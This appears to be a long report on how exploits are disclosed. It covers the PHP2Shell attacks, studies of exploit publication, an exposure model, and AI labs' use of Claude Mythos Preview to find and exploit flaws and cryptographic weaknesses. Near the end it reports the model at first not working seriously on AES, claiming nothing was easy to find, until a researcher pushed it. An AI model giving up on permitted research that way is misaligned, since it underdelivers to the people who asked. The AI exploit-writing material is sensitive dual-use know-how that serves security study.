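Security companies disagree about when the attacks on PHP began. Greig (2026) reports in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* that Amazon found attempts dating back to October 17. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) dates its earliest suspicious request to October 20 at 21:57 UTC, about 16 hours before the fix. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) dates its first to October 21 at 08:36 UTC, less than an hour after Chainguard's release.

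All three can be right, because each company sees only the requests that reach its own decoys, which are computers put on the internet to attract attackers. OffSeq has a small set of decoys and Amazon a much larger one. GreyNoise's count starts on October 21.

OffSeq is also less sure of its date. The October 20 requests were unusually large, which fits one way of exploiting the flaw, but they lacked a field that clearer exploit attempts contained. That field hadn't appeared on OffSeq's decoys in the six weeks before October 20. It first appeared on October 21 at 16:21 UTC, more than two hours after the official release. The October 20 requests came about two hours after Calif's video, so the video may have prompted them, but the timing is the only evidence.

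Amazon's date, October 17, is harder to explain because it was three days before the leak. Dozens of organizations already knew about the flaw, and Chainguard was helping to test the fixes that day. The requests could have come from one of these organizations, from someone they had told, or from an attacker who had found the flaw independently. If an attacker had found it, the embargo was protecting users less well than its members believed.

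*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the release. By the morning of October 26, a research group in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Some attempts came from networks of hijacked computers, whose operators try each new flaw to add more machines. But dozens of experts told Greig on October 23 that no attempts had succeeded, and that most public exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions.

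The first proven successes were against decoys that researchers had deliberately left vulnerable. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded attackers opening 35 shells on decoys running an old version of PHP. Karimi had chosen a setup that made the attack easier, so his result proves that some attackers had working code, but not that it would work on most real servers. GreyNoise confirmed its first success on October 28, a week after the fix. By that evening it had recorded about 209,000 attempts and two successes, both from the same address. Those figures don't give a success rate, because many of the attempts were presumably against decoys that nobody could have taken over.

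Claims about real victims have been unreliable. Sophos reported a successful attack and then retracted the report. On October 23, Unit 42 linked an attack on a European government agency to the PHP flaws, but two days later it said it couldn't confirm the link. As of the afternoon of October 26, there was still no known public report of a real victim.

Two days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls in attacks on targets in four countries and had broken into a network connected with the US government. If the report is correct, this is the first known damage, and a capable group was using the flaw selectively while most other attackers were failing. Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) called the flaws "widely exploited" in November, but gave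 no figures for victims.

Dusch told Barnes in October that the same mistake could occur in many places and that missing one would be a problem. In November PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that one of them resulted from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. PHP had disclosed another of the seven on October 23, nearly four weeks before repairing it. That flaw affected only sites with an unusual configuration, and owners could protect themselves by changing one setting, so an early warning was more useful to them than no warning until the repair was ready.

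### What withholding gained

Withholding the exploit gained much more time for PHP than for WordPress. Attackers had the leaked video, the fix and AI models to help them, but the first proof of a working attack on a decoy came about five days after the release. The finders of wp2shell had less than two days before mass attacks. PHP probably got more time because its memory flaw is hard to exploit reliably on servers with different settings. An attacker has to make the program run out of memory at exactly the right moment. BlueKeep was hard to exploit for similar reasons.

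The security company Trail of Bits built a reliable exploit for PHP2Shell. Its chief executive, Dan Guido, says the exploit works against standard configurations under normal load and gives full control of the server. The company had not released it by October 26. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs expected "a much bigger mess" if anyone used such an exploit against ordinary WordPress sites. Trail of Bits was withholding an exploit that attackers evidently couldn't produce in a few hours, even with AI.

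The number of machines this delay protected is much harder to estimate. Greig cites a VirusTotal analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them reported versions that PHP no longer supports, and only 85,000 were running the latest releases available just before the fix. This suggests that few owners update quickly, though it may exaggerate the problem because some distributors repair old versions without changing the main version number. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive the fix. A few hours of silence don't help the owners of those systems, who are safer only until a reliable exploit is available, which could take months.

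McKee makes the familiar argument that capable attackers will build their own exploits, so secrecy mainly harms defenders, who can't test their protections. He adds that AI has made publication more useful to defenders, since a security company can give an exploit to a model and get detection rules within seconds. He admits that unskilled attackers also run published code, and that reckless disclosure does harm.

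He is right that the three embargoes and withheld write-ups didn't stop capable attackers for long. But faster rebuilding also weakens the case for publishing exploit code. If a skilled attacker can recreate an exploit from the fix in a few hours, a skilled defender can do the same and write detection rules without waiting for the finder. Unskilled attackers gain the most from getting finished code immediately, and for WordPress, automatic updates protect the most sites in those first hours.

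Even without a public exploit, defenders also received much of what McKee wants. Searchlight gave every WordPress owner a way to test for exposure, and Cloudflare could prepare its rules before PHP's release. But private help reaches only the people the finders choose, and the PHP team had to tell many people to protect a language used by most of the web. Telling more companies meant that more users would have a fix ready on the first day, but it also made the secret harder to keep. With close to 100 companies and projects involved, the secret held until two days before the planned release.

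## What interviews and measurements show across many exploits

Slammer and PHP2Shell became famous because they were unusual, so they are a poor guide to what happens after someone publishes an ordinary exploit. To learn more, researchers have interviewed people who write exploits and counted attacks on thousands of flaws.

### Sixteen exploit writers

For their 2026 study, Al Alsadi and colleagues sought people who had built at least one proof of concept from start to finish. They posted a registration form on social media and mailing lists, approached people on LinkedIn and at conferences, and asked participants to suggest others. The form received 33 responses. From these and their other contacts, they chose 16 people, all men, from five continents. Most were penetration testers, whom companies pay to try to break into their systems.

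The researchers checked many of the men's claims against public credits for finding flaws, and some participants ran their exploits on a shared screen. Others had signed secrecy agreements and could only describe their work. Exploit writers who agree to an interview may be more careful than those who refuse, and anyone discussing the misuse of his own code has a reason to sound responsible. But the study includes people whom histories of famous exploits leave out. Six of the 16 reported no public exploits, and one of those six had written about 2,000 exploits.

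Several interviewees took pride in working code. "For me only the code counts", one said, and another most enjoyed writing weaponized exploits. The virus writers Gordon studied had also wanted to prove what they could do. This pride is awkward because making an exploit more reliable makes it both better evidence and a better weapon.

One participant compared an exploit to a knife, which a person can use to feed a family or to kill somebody. Al Alsadi and colleagues see this as a way of passing responsibility to whoever uses the tool, which lets the writer carry on despite the risk of misuse. One weakness of the comparison is that a knife maker sells each knife to one customer, while someone who publishes an exploit gives it to every attacker at once. Another participant found it harder to pass on responsibility. After a full exploit he had helped write "ended up in the wrong hands" and harmed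 several organizations, he distanced himself from such work.

Many interviewees decided what to publish based on how the software's maker treated them. One man reported a flaw to Microsoft, got no useful reply and published his script online. A fix arrived three days later, though Microsoft may already have been working on it. Another tried to report a flaw in smart lights, and the maker told him to go away. A third rarely gives companies his real exploit code, because he has heard of people who submitted theirs and found it online a few days later. The researchers conclude that makers' responsiveness matters most in these decisions, and recommend that makers acknowledge every report within 48 hours. Sixteen interviews can show that a poor response sometimes leads to publication, but they are too few to establish that responsiveness matters most.

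Most of those who published waited before doing so. One gives users a few months to install the fix, and another withholds weaponized exploits for a year or two. A few had been less scrupulous. One had sold exploits, and had once kept quiet about a flaw in Facebook for about two months because he was using it himself.

The same man described telling an anonymous online group about a partial discovery, that he could run certain commands on a Microsoft website. A skilled stranger in the group needed only this hint, and no AI, to build a complete attack. The stranger knocked the servers out for two or three minutes and disappeared without sharing the code.

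Two participants recommended AI for writing exploits, one as a way "to make a good starting point". Al Alsadi and colleagues argue that such help makes writers more confident and encourages them to write more complete exploits. That is plausible, but the participants described AI as a programming assistant, whereas by July 2026 a model had itself found wp2shell.

### Counting attacks on 60,000 flaws

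*Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021), by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, covers almost 60,000 flaws that entered the public catalogue between 2017 and 2020. Kenna, which sells software that ranks which flaws companies should fix first, gave Cyentia records from nearly 500 organizations with 13 million computers and other devices. Fortinet, which makes firewalls, added records of attacks.

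Someone had published exploit code for 6.5% of these flaws, attackers had used 3.7% of them, and 1.3% fell into both groups. About two thirds of the flaws that attackers used had no known public exploit. Still, 20% of the flaws with public code had known attacks, compared with 2.6% of the rest.

Among the flaws that attackers used, those with public exploit code drew almost 15 times as much attack activity as those without it, across six times as many organizations. These figures count attempts that sensors detected, whether or not they succeeded. They also do not distinguish between a file that only crashes a program and a weaponized exploit.

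Cyentia then compared exploits published before the fix with those published after it. When the exploit came first, attacks happened 98 days earlier on average. Owners also took longer to install the fix, an average of 63 days against 53, although supporters of early publication would expect the opposite. SC Media's *Publishing exploits early doesn’t encourage patching or help defense, data shows* reports that 46.3% of systems had the fix after three months when the exploit came first, compared with 49.1% when the fix came first. Security companies took a median of 27 days to release rules for detecting attacks when the exploit came first, and four days when the fix did.

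People also quote a figure of 47 days for the earlier start of attacks. *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* (2020), by Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute, reached that figure by following 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers had used. The later study, which reported 98 days, followed more flaws for longer. The gap between attacks on the two groups of flaws grows over time, so a longer study produces a larger average. If Cyentia had watched for another year, it might well have reported more than 98 days.

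The 98-day and 47-day figures are both easy to misread. Cyentia calculated the 98 days by comparing attacks on one group of flaws with attacks on another, but Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* reported that "attackers gain a 98-day advantage over defenders" and explained this as the time during which attackers work faster than defenders. Kenna Security's press release *Responsible Exposure?* (2020) had already called the 47 days a "head start".

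### Attractive flaws

It is much harder to say whether the published exploits caused the extra attacks, because researchers like to write exploits for the same flaws that criminals like to attack. These flaws are easy to exploit and give an attacker full control of a type of machine that many companies own.

Suppose 100 flaws are attractive to criminals and 900 are less attractive. Researchers publish exploits for 50 flaws in each group. Criminals ignore these exploits and attack 20% of the attractive flaws and 2% of the others. They therefore attack 11 of the 100 flaws with a public exploit (11%) and 27 of the 900 without one (3%). Flaws with public exploits are almost four times as likely to be attacked, even though publishing the exploits had no effect on the attacks.

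The order of events causes a similar problem. Some exploits become public before a fix because criminals are already using them and someone has obtained a copy. Flaws with an early exploit may also be in products that are hard to update, from makers who ignore reports, which would explain the slow repairs.

Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute acknowledged in 2020 that they needed to account for such differences between flaws. In 2021 they partly did so in one comparison, which covered only flaws that let an attacker run code remotely. Among these, flaws with public exploits had almost 30 times as much attack activity as those without. These flaws are more alike than flaws in general, but some are still much more attractive to attackers than others.

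Two other findings make it less likely that attractiveness explains everything. In the 2020 data, attackers showed only a very weak preference for widely used products. Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute's first *Prioritization to Prediction* reported that detected attacks rose fivefold when exploit code came out. This before-and-after comparison is more convincing than one between different flaws, because a flaw doesn't become more attractive overnight. But part of the rise could come from better detection, since security companies use published exploits to write their detection rules.

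Cyentia tested that explanation in 2021. If attacks had been going on undetected, sensors should have recorded a burst of them on the day a new detection rule arrived. They recorded less than 0.2% of all attack activity that day. For 17% of the flaws, however, the first known attack appeared on the day the rule arrived, so some attackers had probably been exploiting flaws before anyone could detect them.

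Kenna paid for this research, and its business depends on the idea that companies should fix some flaws before others. The study recommends watching for new exploits and using them to set priorities, a service Kenna sells. Kenna therefore had a reason to want a strong link between exploits and attacks. It is less clear that the company gained anything by condemning the publication of exploits.

The study's conclusions still go further than its data. Kenna's co-founder Ed Bellis told the press that the research "should remove any doubt" about the harm. The study suggests that releasing exploits at all helps attackers more than defenders, but it tested the benefits only for exploits released before a fix. It also says that early exploits don't make patches come out faster, but it measured how fast customers installed them. An exploit could push a reluctant maker into writing a fix without affecting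 how soon customers install it.

### Earlier studies of disclosure

Academic researchers had studied these questions since the early 2000s. For *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang used 14 decoy computers to count attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws. They recorded traffic during nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003.

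When a maker fixed a flaw that nobody had publicly described, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. When it fixed a flaw that was already public, attacks fell at once, although they crept up again later. We would expect this pattern if attackers learn about secret flaws from the fixes. When they already know about a flaw, a fix mostly leaves them with fewer targets.

Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until someone published the flaws, then fell quickly. This supports the view that attackers often know about a flaw before its victims do. But decoys mostly catch people who attack addresses at random, and the study covers announcements of flaws, whether or not they included an exploit. Arora and colleagues also cite earlier work, partly by the same researchers, which found that software makers released fixes sooner when a flaw became public early.

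*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) looked at the attacks that decoys miss. Bilge and Dumitras, who both worked for the antivirus company Symantec, searched its records of files on 11 million customers' computers for malicious files that had appeared before the flaws they exploited became public. They found 18 such flaws from 2008 to 2011, including 11 that were not previously known to have been used as zero-days.

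The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, and the longest went on for 30 months. Most hit only a few computers. After the flaws became public, the number of attacks grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000. A company that spies had already broken into could now find out and protect itself, but millions of people the spies had ignored became targets for ordinary criminals. Both sides of the argument over publication can therefore cite this study. It doesn't separate the effect of announcing a flaw from the effect of publishing an exploit, and it can't include flaws that are still secret.

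*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made the first attack likely to come sooner, and attacks then spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. A Temple University summary of the study adds that the total number of attacks stayed the same. Attackers were more active at first and lost interest earlier. The same number of attacks is likely to do more damage if they come earlier, because fewer owners have installed the fix.

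A public exploit changes both which flaws owners repair first and which ones attackers choose, according to a 2020 history of exploit timelines by Householder and others, cited by Al Alsadi and colleagues. A simple count of attacks combines the two effects, so it can't be used to measure either one alone.

### How soon attacks begin

News reports tend to give the fastest attack anyone has seen. Al Alsadi and colleagues cite two figures from reports published in 2024: an average of one hour and seven minutes from an exploit's publication to its use, and cases of 22 minutes. They describe the difference as a dramatic reduction, but they are comparing an average with a record, and most groups of attacks with an average of 67 minutes will include some that took 22.

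Researchers using decoy systems have seen slower attacks. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* describes one that came within six days of the exploit's publication, against a Fortinet product that controls access to company networks. In Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute's 2020 data, sensors detected the first attack within 30 days for about half of the 473 flaws. Attackers then took about two and a half months to reach half of the organizations they would eventually target. More than 18,000 flaws entered the catalogue that year, so attackers are not known to have used most of them.

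Verizon's 2025 report, cited in an essay on longform.social, covers flaws in edge devices, such as the firewalls between a company's network and the internet. It gave a median of zero days until attackers exploited these flaws on a large scale, and a median of 32 days for organizations to fix them completely.

| Figure | What it measures | Fastest or typical |
|---|---|---|
| 22 minutes | Publication of an exploit to its use in an attack | Fastest cases |
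| 1 hour 7 minutes | Publication of an exploit to its use in an attack | Reported as an average |
| Within 6 days | Publication of an exploit to an attack on a decoy | One case |
| About 30 days | First detected attack on flaws from 2019 | Median of the flaws that attackers used |
| 0 days | Mass attacks on edge devices | Median, in Verizon's 2025 report |

A median of zero means that for at least half of these flaws, mass attacks had begun by the day the count started. If that was the day the flaw became public, withholding an exploit afterwards could not have prevented the first attacks. But attackers prize edge devices and can reach them directly from the internet, so the figure doesn't apply to a document viewer or a printer. The wp2shell and PHP2Shell attacks began within days, which is probably also faster than average because both flaws drew so much attention.

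### Exploits that attack their users

Defenders who test their own machines with published exploits face another danger, because some of these programs attack the person who runs them. In *SecurePoC*, El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya (2025) collected 92,602 GitHub projects offering exploits for flaws from 2016 to 2024. Only 20,423 were distinct, and the rest were copies. By March 2025 the owners had taken down about 7,800 of them.

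Ordinary antivirus scans don't help much in finding the fakes, because genuine exploits also look like malicious software. El Yadmani and colleagues wrote a tool that searches for things a genuine exploit seldom needs, such as a fixed internet address or an unexplained ready-to-run program. An experienced analyst then checked a random sample of the flagged projects. Of 312 that contained web addresses or ready-to-run programs, 33 were malicious.

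At that rate, about 508 projects in the whole collection, or 2.5%, would be malicious. Because the sample is small, the true number could be between about 350 and 680. The researchers consider their estimate a minimum because the analyst examined only items that VirusTotal had already marked as suspicious.

A group of attackers that researchers call MUT-1244 published at least 49 fake exploits. In one, the group took real code for a flaw from 2020 and added hidden code that installed a cryptocurrency miner. The group used its GitHub accounts to recommend each other's projects and make them look popular, so a high rating doesn't prove that an exploit is safe.

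Collections such as Metasploit check the exploits they distribute, but GitHub doesn't. If the finder of a flaw keeps the exploit private, a defender in a hurry may download a stranger's unchecked version. This is a reason to release a genuine exploit through a trusted collection, although a checking tool like Searchlight's would meet much of the same need. Some of the people Al Alsadi and colleagues interviewed avoid the problem by writing every exploit from scratch, which most defenders can't do.

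### A calculation of exposure

How much a delay is worth depends on how fast owners install the fix. Suppose N computers lack the fix on the day it comes out, and each day the same fraction of the remaining owners install it. After t days, Ne^(−t/τ) computers are still open to attack, where τ, the patching time constant, is the time it takes about 63% of owners to install the fix.

If attacks start T days after the fix, we can add up the computers that are still open on each day from then on. The total is the exposure, in machine-days:

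exposure = Nτe^(−T/τ)

With 100,000 computers and a τ of 30 days, half the owners have the fix after 21 days, close to the 22 days that Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute found for Google and Microsoft products. If the finder withholds the exploit and attackers need ten days to build their own, the exposure is about 2.15 million machine-days. If the finder publishes the exploit with the fix, T is zero and the exposure is 3 million machine-days.

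Publication might also frighten owners into acting sooner. The two policies would come out equal if τ fell from 30 days to about 21.5, so that half the owners had the fix after 15 days instead of 21. Owners in Kenna's data did not act sooner when an exploit came out before the fix, though those flaws may have been harder to repair.

If attackers with AI can rebuild the exploit in six hours, T is 0.25, and withholding the exploit reduces the exposure only from 3 million to about 2.98 million. Publishing it would result in the same exposure as withholding it if τ fell to about 29.75 days, and almost any extra alarm among owners would reduce τ that much.

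The calculation so far leaves out the people who can attack only because an exploit was published, since they couldn't have built one even with a model's help. If each attacker is equally dangerous to each unpatched computer, doubling the number of attackers doubles the harm done each day a computer stays unpatched, and owners would have to patch twice as fast to keep the total harm the same.

| Attackers if the exploit is public | Break-even τ if attackers would otherwise need 10 days | Break-even τ if they would otherwise need 6 hours |
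|---|---|---|
| The same number | 21.5 days | 29.75 days |
| Twice as many | 10.7 days | 14.9 days |
| 15 times as many | 1.4 days | 2.0 days |

The last row is based on Kenna's figure of 15 times as much attack activity, all of it attributed to publication, which is surely too pessimistic. But even with only twice as many attackers, half the owners would have to install the fix within about ten days in the six-hour case. The extra attackers can therefore matter more than the delay, although publication would add fewer of them if AI let unskilled people build exploits themselves.

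The formula also shows that a waiting period like Project Zero's 30 days helps most where software updates quickly. In the example, waiting 30 days cuts exposure to attackers who depend on the published exploit from 3 million machine-days to 1.1 million. But across all the products in Kenna's comparison, owners took 97 days to close half of their open flaws even when the fix came before the exploit. That corresponds to a τ of about 140 days, at which the same wait cuts the exposure by only 19%.

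Real owners don't follow such a smooth curve. In the 2020 data, they fixed half of their machines in about a month but took five months to reach 80%, while the formula predicts 70 days. The slowest owners stay exposed under either policy. A worm as fast as Slammer also changes the result, because it can infect every vulnerable computer in minutes. If it arrives on day ten of the example, it infects about 72,000 computers. If it arrives on the day the fix is released, it infects all 100,000, even if their owners would have patched quickly.

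The formula also counts only exposure after the fix, so it leaves out what a demonstration can achieve before then. Suppose attackers are already using the flaw in secret, and a deadline or a convincing private demonstration leads the maker to release the fix 30 days sooner. That spares 100,000 computers 30 days of exposure each, or 3 million machine-days, as much as the entire exposure after the fix.

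## Claude Mythos Preview and the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In 2026 AI laboratories began to find serious flaws faster than anyone could fix them. Whenever they announced flaws, they also had to decide how much to reveal about what their models could do. Anthropic decided differently in April, in July, and in December, when it made the decision together with OpenAI.

| Date | What the models found | What the laboratories published | What they withheld |
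|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Thousands of zero-days in widely used software | Test results, a few flaws already fixed, fingerprints of secret documents | The model, and details of the unfixed flaws |
| July | Faster attacks on HAWK, which nobody uses yet, and on a weakened form of AES | Full papers, with working code for HAWK | Details of several smaller results |
| December 5 | Weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet | That the weaknesses exist, and that newer standards don't share them | The methods, the dates and the names of the affected algorithms |

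### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it would not release to the public yet. About 50 organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon's cloud business, got access through a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic wanted them to repair the most important software before other companies released equally capable models.

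*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used the model to search software for flaws. The researchers put a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to test its guesses and wrote a report with a proof of concept. Many copies worked at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain a flaw. Another copy then filtered out reports that were wrong or trivial. Hired specialists checked the most serious remaining reports before Anthropic contacted the software's maker.

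A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000. They found a 27-year-old flaw that let a stranger crash a machine over the network, along with several dozen lesser findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

The most quoted result concerns Firefox. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found vulnerabilities in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, and Mozilla had fixed them. Anthropic then had Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview try to write exploits for the old version. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway in 29 more. These figures count attempts, not separate flaws. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Opus 4.6 never got beyond the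 third of five levels of severity, while Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully updated programs.

Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. If this happens regularly, the model greatly increases what people without security skills can do. The anecdote doesn't include the number of overnight attempts that failed.

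Anthropic described only a handful of the vulnerabilities it had found because over 99% of them were still unfixed. It promised to publish its documents on the others once disclosure was complete, and no later than 135 days (90 plus 45) after reporting each flaw. That is close to Project Zero's schedule. But the deadline runs from the report, and Anthropic would not report a serious flaw until the specialists had checked it. Thousands of flaws were still waiting for that check, so they had no deadline.

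### How a hash commitment works

Anthropic was asking readers to believe in flaws that it wouldn't describe. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify, and they published hash commitments so that people could hold the company to those claims later. A hash commitment is a short fingerprint of a secret document, and it works in four steps:

1. The researchers describe the flaw or the exploit in a file, which they keep secret.
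2. They run the file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Anthropic used one called SHA-3.
3. They publish the string.
4. After the fix or the deadline, they publish the file. Anyone can run it through the same function and compare the result with the string.

Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string. One of Anthropic's strings has 56 characters, each with 16 possible values, so there are 2^224 possible strings. Finding two different files with the same string would require trying about 2^112 files, far more than all the world's computers could manage. The researchers therefore can't swap the file for a better one later.

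Outsiders can't work backwards from the string to the file either, but they can guess its contents. If the file contained only the name of a popular program, an attacker could hash the names of all popular programs and see which one matched. A detailed report is too long to guess, and adding a line of random characters protects even a short file.

A matching string proves that the file existed in exactly this form when the researchers published the string. Anthropic couldn't, for example, wait for other people to announce flaws and then pretend to have known about them in April. But readers can't tell whether the exploit works until they can open the file and test it. The match also doesn't prove that the model found the flaw without help, or show how many attempts failed. A dishonest company could commit to twenty claims and reveal only those that turned out well, so somebody has to keep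 a list of the commitments and ask about any that aren't revealed.

Anthropic planned to replace each string on its page with a link to the document. Readers who want to check a document therefore need a saved copy of the April page, so they can compare the document with the original string. For any flaw Anthropic had reported by April 7, the document was due by August 20. In July the page still showed the string for an unfixed flaw in a virtual machine monitor, a program that cloud companies use to keep their customers' systems apart. The rule allowed this, but outsiders couldn't calculate the exact deadline because Anthropic hadn't said when it reported the flaw.

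### Missing evidence and selective access

Ten days after the announcement, Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, called Anthropic's restraint responsible but compared its evidence to a highlight reel. They asked how often the model reported flaws that weren't there. Other researchers had found that models that catch nearly every real flaw also report plausible but nonexistent ones in correct code. If a model raises thousands of false alarms, experts still have to sort through them, so it would help an unskilled attacker much less than the successes suggest.

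Anthropic's announcement partly answers this. Most of the flaws it described were memory errors, which a standard testing tool can confirm by detecting them as the program runs. Mozilla had received 112 reports of this kind from Opus 4.6, and all were real. Specialists also reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. But the model had already filtered those reports, and Carlini and colleagues don't say they chose the 198 at random. Flaws that don't corrupt memory, such as a login page that accepts the wrong password, are also harder to confirm automatically.

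Schneier and Lie themselves show how easily people exaggerate such results when repeating them. They wrote that Mythos had turned flaws it found in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, but Opus 4.6 had found those flaws, and updated browsers were not vulnerable to them.

Their second complaint was about who got access to the model. The large software companies in Project Glasswing make the browsers and operating systems that are best covered in models' training data. Hospitals, power companies and regional banks often depend on specialized software that few people outside those industries have examined. Schneier and Lie thought an attacker who knew such a field could use a model like Mythos very effectively, while defenders there did not have it. They asked for funded access for academics and specialists, and objected that a private company was deciding alone whose systems to protect first.

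Giving more people access would also create more chances for someone to steal or misuse the model. PHP's embargo, which covered many companies, broke later that year. But a laboratory can share a model's findings without sharing the model. Anthropic could have searched medical software itself and reported the results, though it would have needed help from people who understand the equipment.

Other critics thought the claims of danger were advertising. Under the essay on Schneier's blog, one reader called the claim that Mythos was too dangerous to release "pure marketing hype" and compared it to what OpenAI had said about GPT-2 in 2019. Another pointed out that there had been no flood of critical fixes. This was weak evidence, because only ten days had passed and Anthropic itself said that makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws. The announcement was certainly good publicity, but it could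 still be true.

According to Schneier and Lie, the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. Anthropic had already announced where the flaws were, so Aisle could skip most of the searching. The result suggests that public models could already recognize such flaws when told where to look, but it doesn't show that they would have found them in a whole operating system.

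That June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but said it was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding them. This fits both the Firefox test, in which the model started from known flaws, and Aisle's experiment.

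### How long the head start lasted

Project Glasswing could protect people only if its members fixed flaws before attackers had similar models. By April 7 the makers of OpenBSD had fixed the 27-year-old flaw, and version 8.1 of FFmpeg, a program that many video services use, included fixes for three others. These were a tiny part of the total, because there were limits to how many reports Anthropic's specialists could check and how many flaws the volunteers who maintain much open-source software could repair.

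OpenAI announced its own restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, within ten days of Anthropic's announcement. On June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. In July, Adam Kues used another OpenAI model to find wp2shell.

The members of Project Glasswing therefore had a lead of roughly two to three months over other people who wanted to use such a model. Safeguards may have lengthened the lead over criminals. But Anthropic's rule let a flaw stay secret for up to 135 days, about four and a half months, so some software makers were probably still working on fixes when outsiders could start looking for the same flaws. The lead was long enough for a large company that updates its software every few weeks, but a small project that received dozens of reports at once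 would have needed much longer.

### HAWK and seven rounds of AES

In July Anthropic published two results about weaknesses that Mythos Preview had found in cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep data secret and prove who sent it. The weaknesses were in the mathematics itself, whereas Anthropic's models had until then mostly found mistakes in how programmers used it.

The first result concerns HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which let a browser check that it has reached a bank's real website. Quantum computers use quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers, and a large enough one could break most signature methods in use today. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is therefore choosing replacements, and HAWK had remained a candidate through two years of expert review.

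HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would allow a faster attack, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find such a symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Mythos Preview found one in about 60 hours. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell by a factor of 67 million, from 2^64 steps to 2^38. Larger keys are still far too hard to break. Doubling the key size would restore HAWK's strength but remove most of its advantages over competing schemes.

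The second result concerns AES, the cipher that encrypts much of the world's data. AES-128 scrambles a message in ten rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. Mythos Preview sped up the best attack of its kind on seven-round AES-128 by a factor of 200 to 800. The attacker would first have to get the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice. Encrypting that many at a billion messages a second would take more than a quadrillion years.

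The HAWK paper comes with code, so anyone can create a new key for the smallest version of HAWK, run the attack and see whether it recovers the key, without having to trust Anthropic or understand lattices. Nobody will ever run the attack on AES, so a sceptic has to follow the argument on paper. The model found the attack in about a week, and Anthropic reports that two of its researchers, who weren't experts in cryptography, then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. A proof that a computer can check would save some of that work, but an expert would still have to confirm that the proved statement describes the real attack.

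Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June, about a month before publication, and they agreed to announce it jointly on NIST's public mailing list. Anthropic also consulted academics and gave advance copies to the US government and other companies. No product used HAWK yet, and the attack on AES didn't affect the full cipher, so nobody needed time to install a fix and full publication gave criminals nothing to attack.

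The same post mentions further results without describing the methods, because Anthropic was still studying them. One attack, on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, takes less than an hour on an ordinary desktop computer. For the time being, readers had no more evidence for these attacks than for the undisclosed flaws from April.

Anthropic was unusually open about how it got the results. Each result cost about $100,000. At first, the model wouldn't work seriously on AES and produced messages saying that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher replied that models tend to treat such problems as impossible and don't try. The researcher then sent three more substantial messages, each pushing the model to keep looking for something new, and three days later it had the main idea. Anthropic published these messages and the model's reasoning when it found the idea. Another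 laboratory could learn from them that repeatedly pushing a model to keep trying can produce results, even on the most studied cipher in the world.

The post ends by asking what researchers should do if a model finds a weakness that matters immediately. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that AI companies and the US government had been talking privately about encryption since that summer.

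### A warning without a method

On December 2 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government secrets, told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA's stated reason was that AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a separate statement the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the advice.

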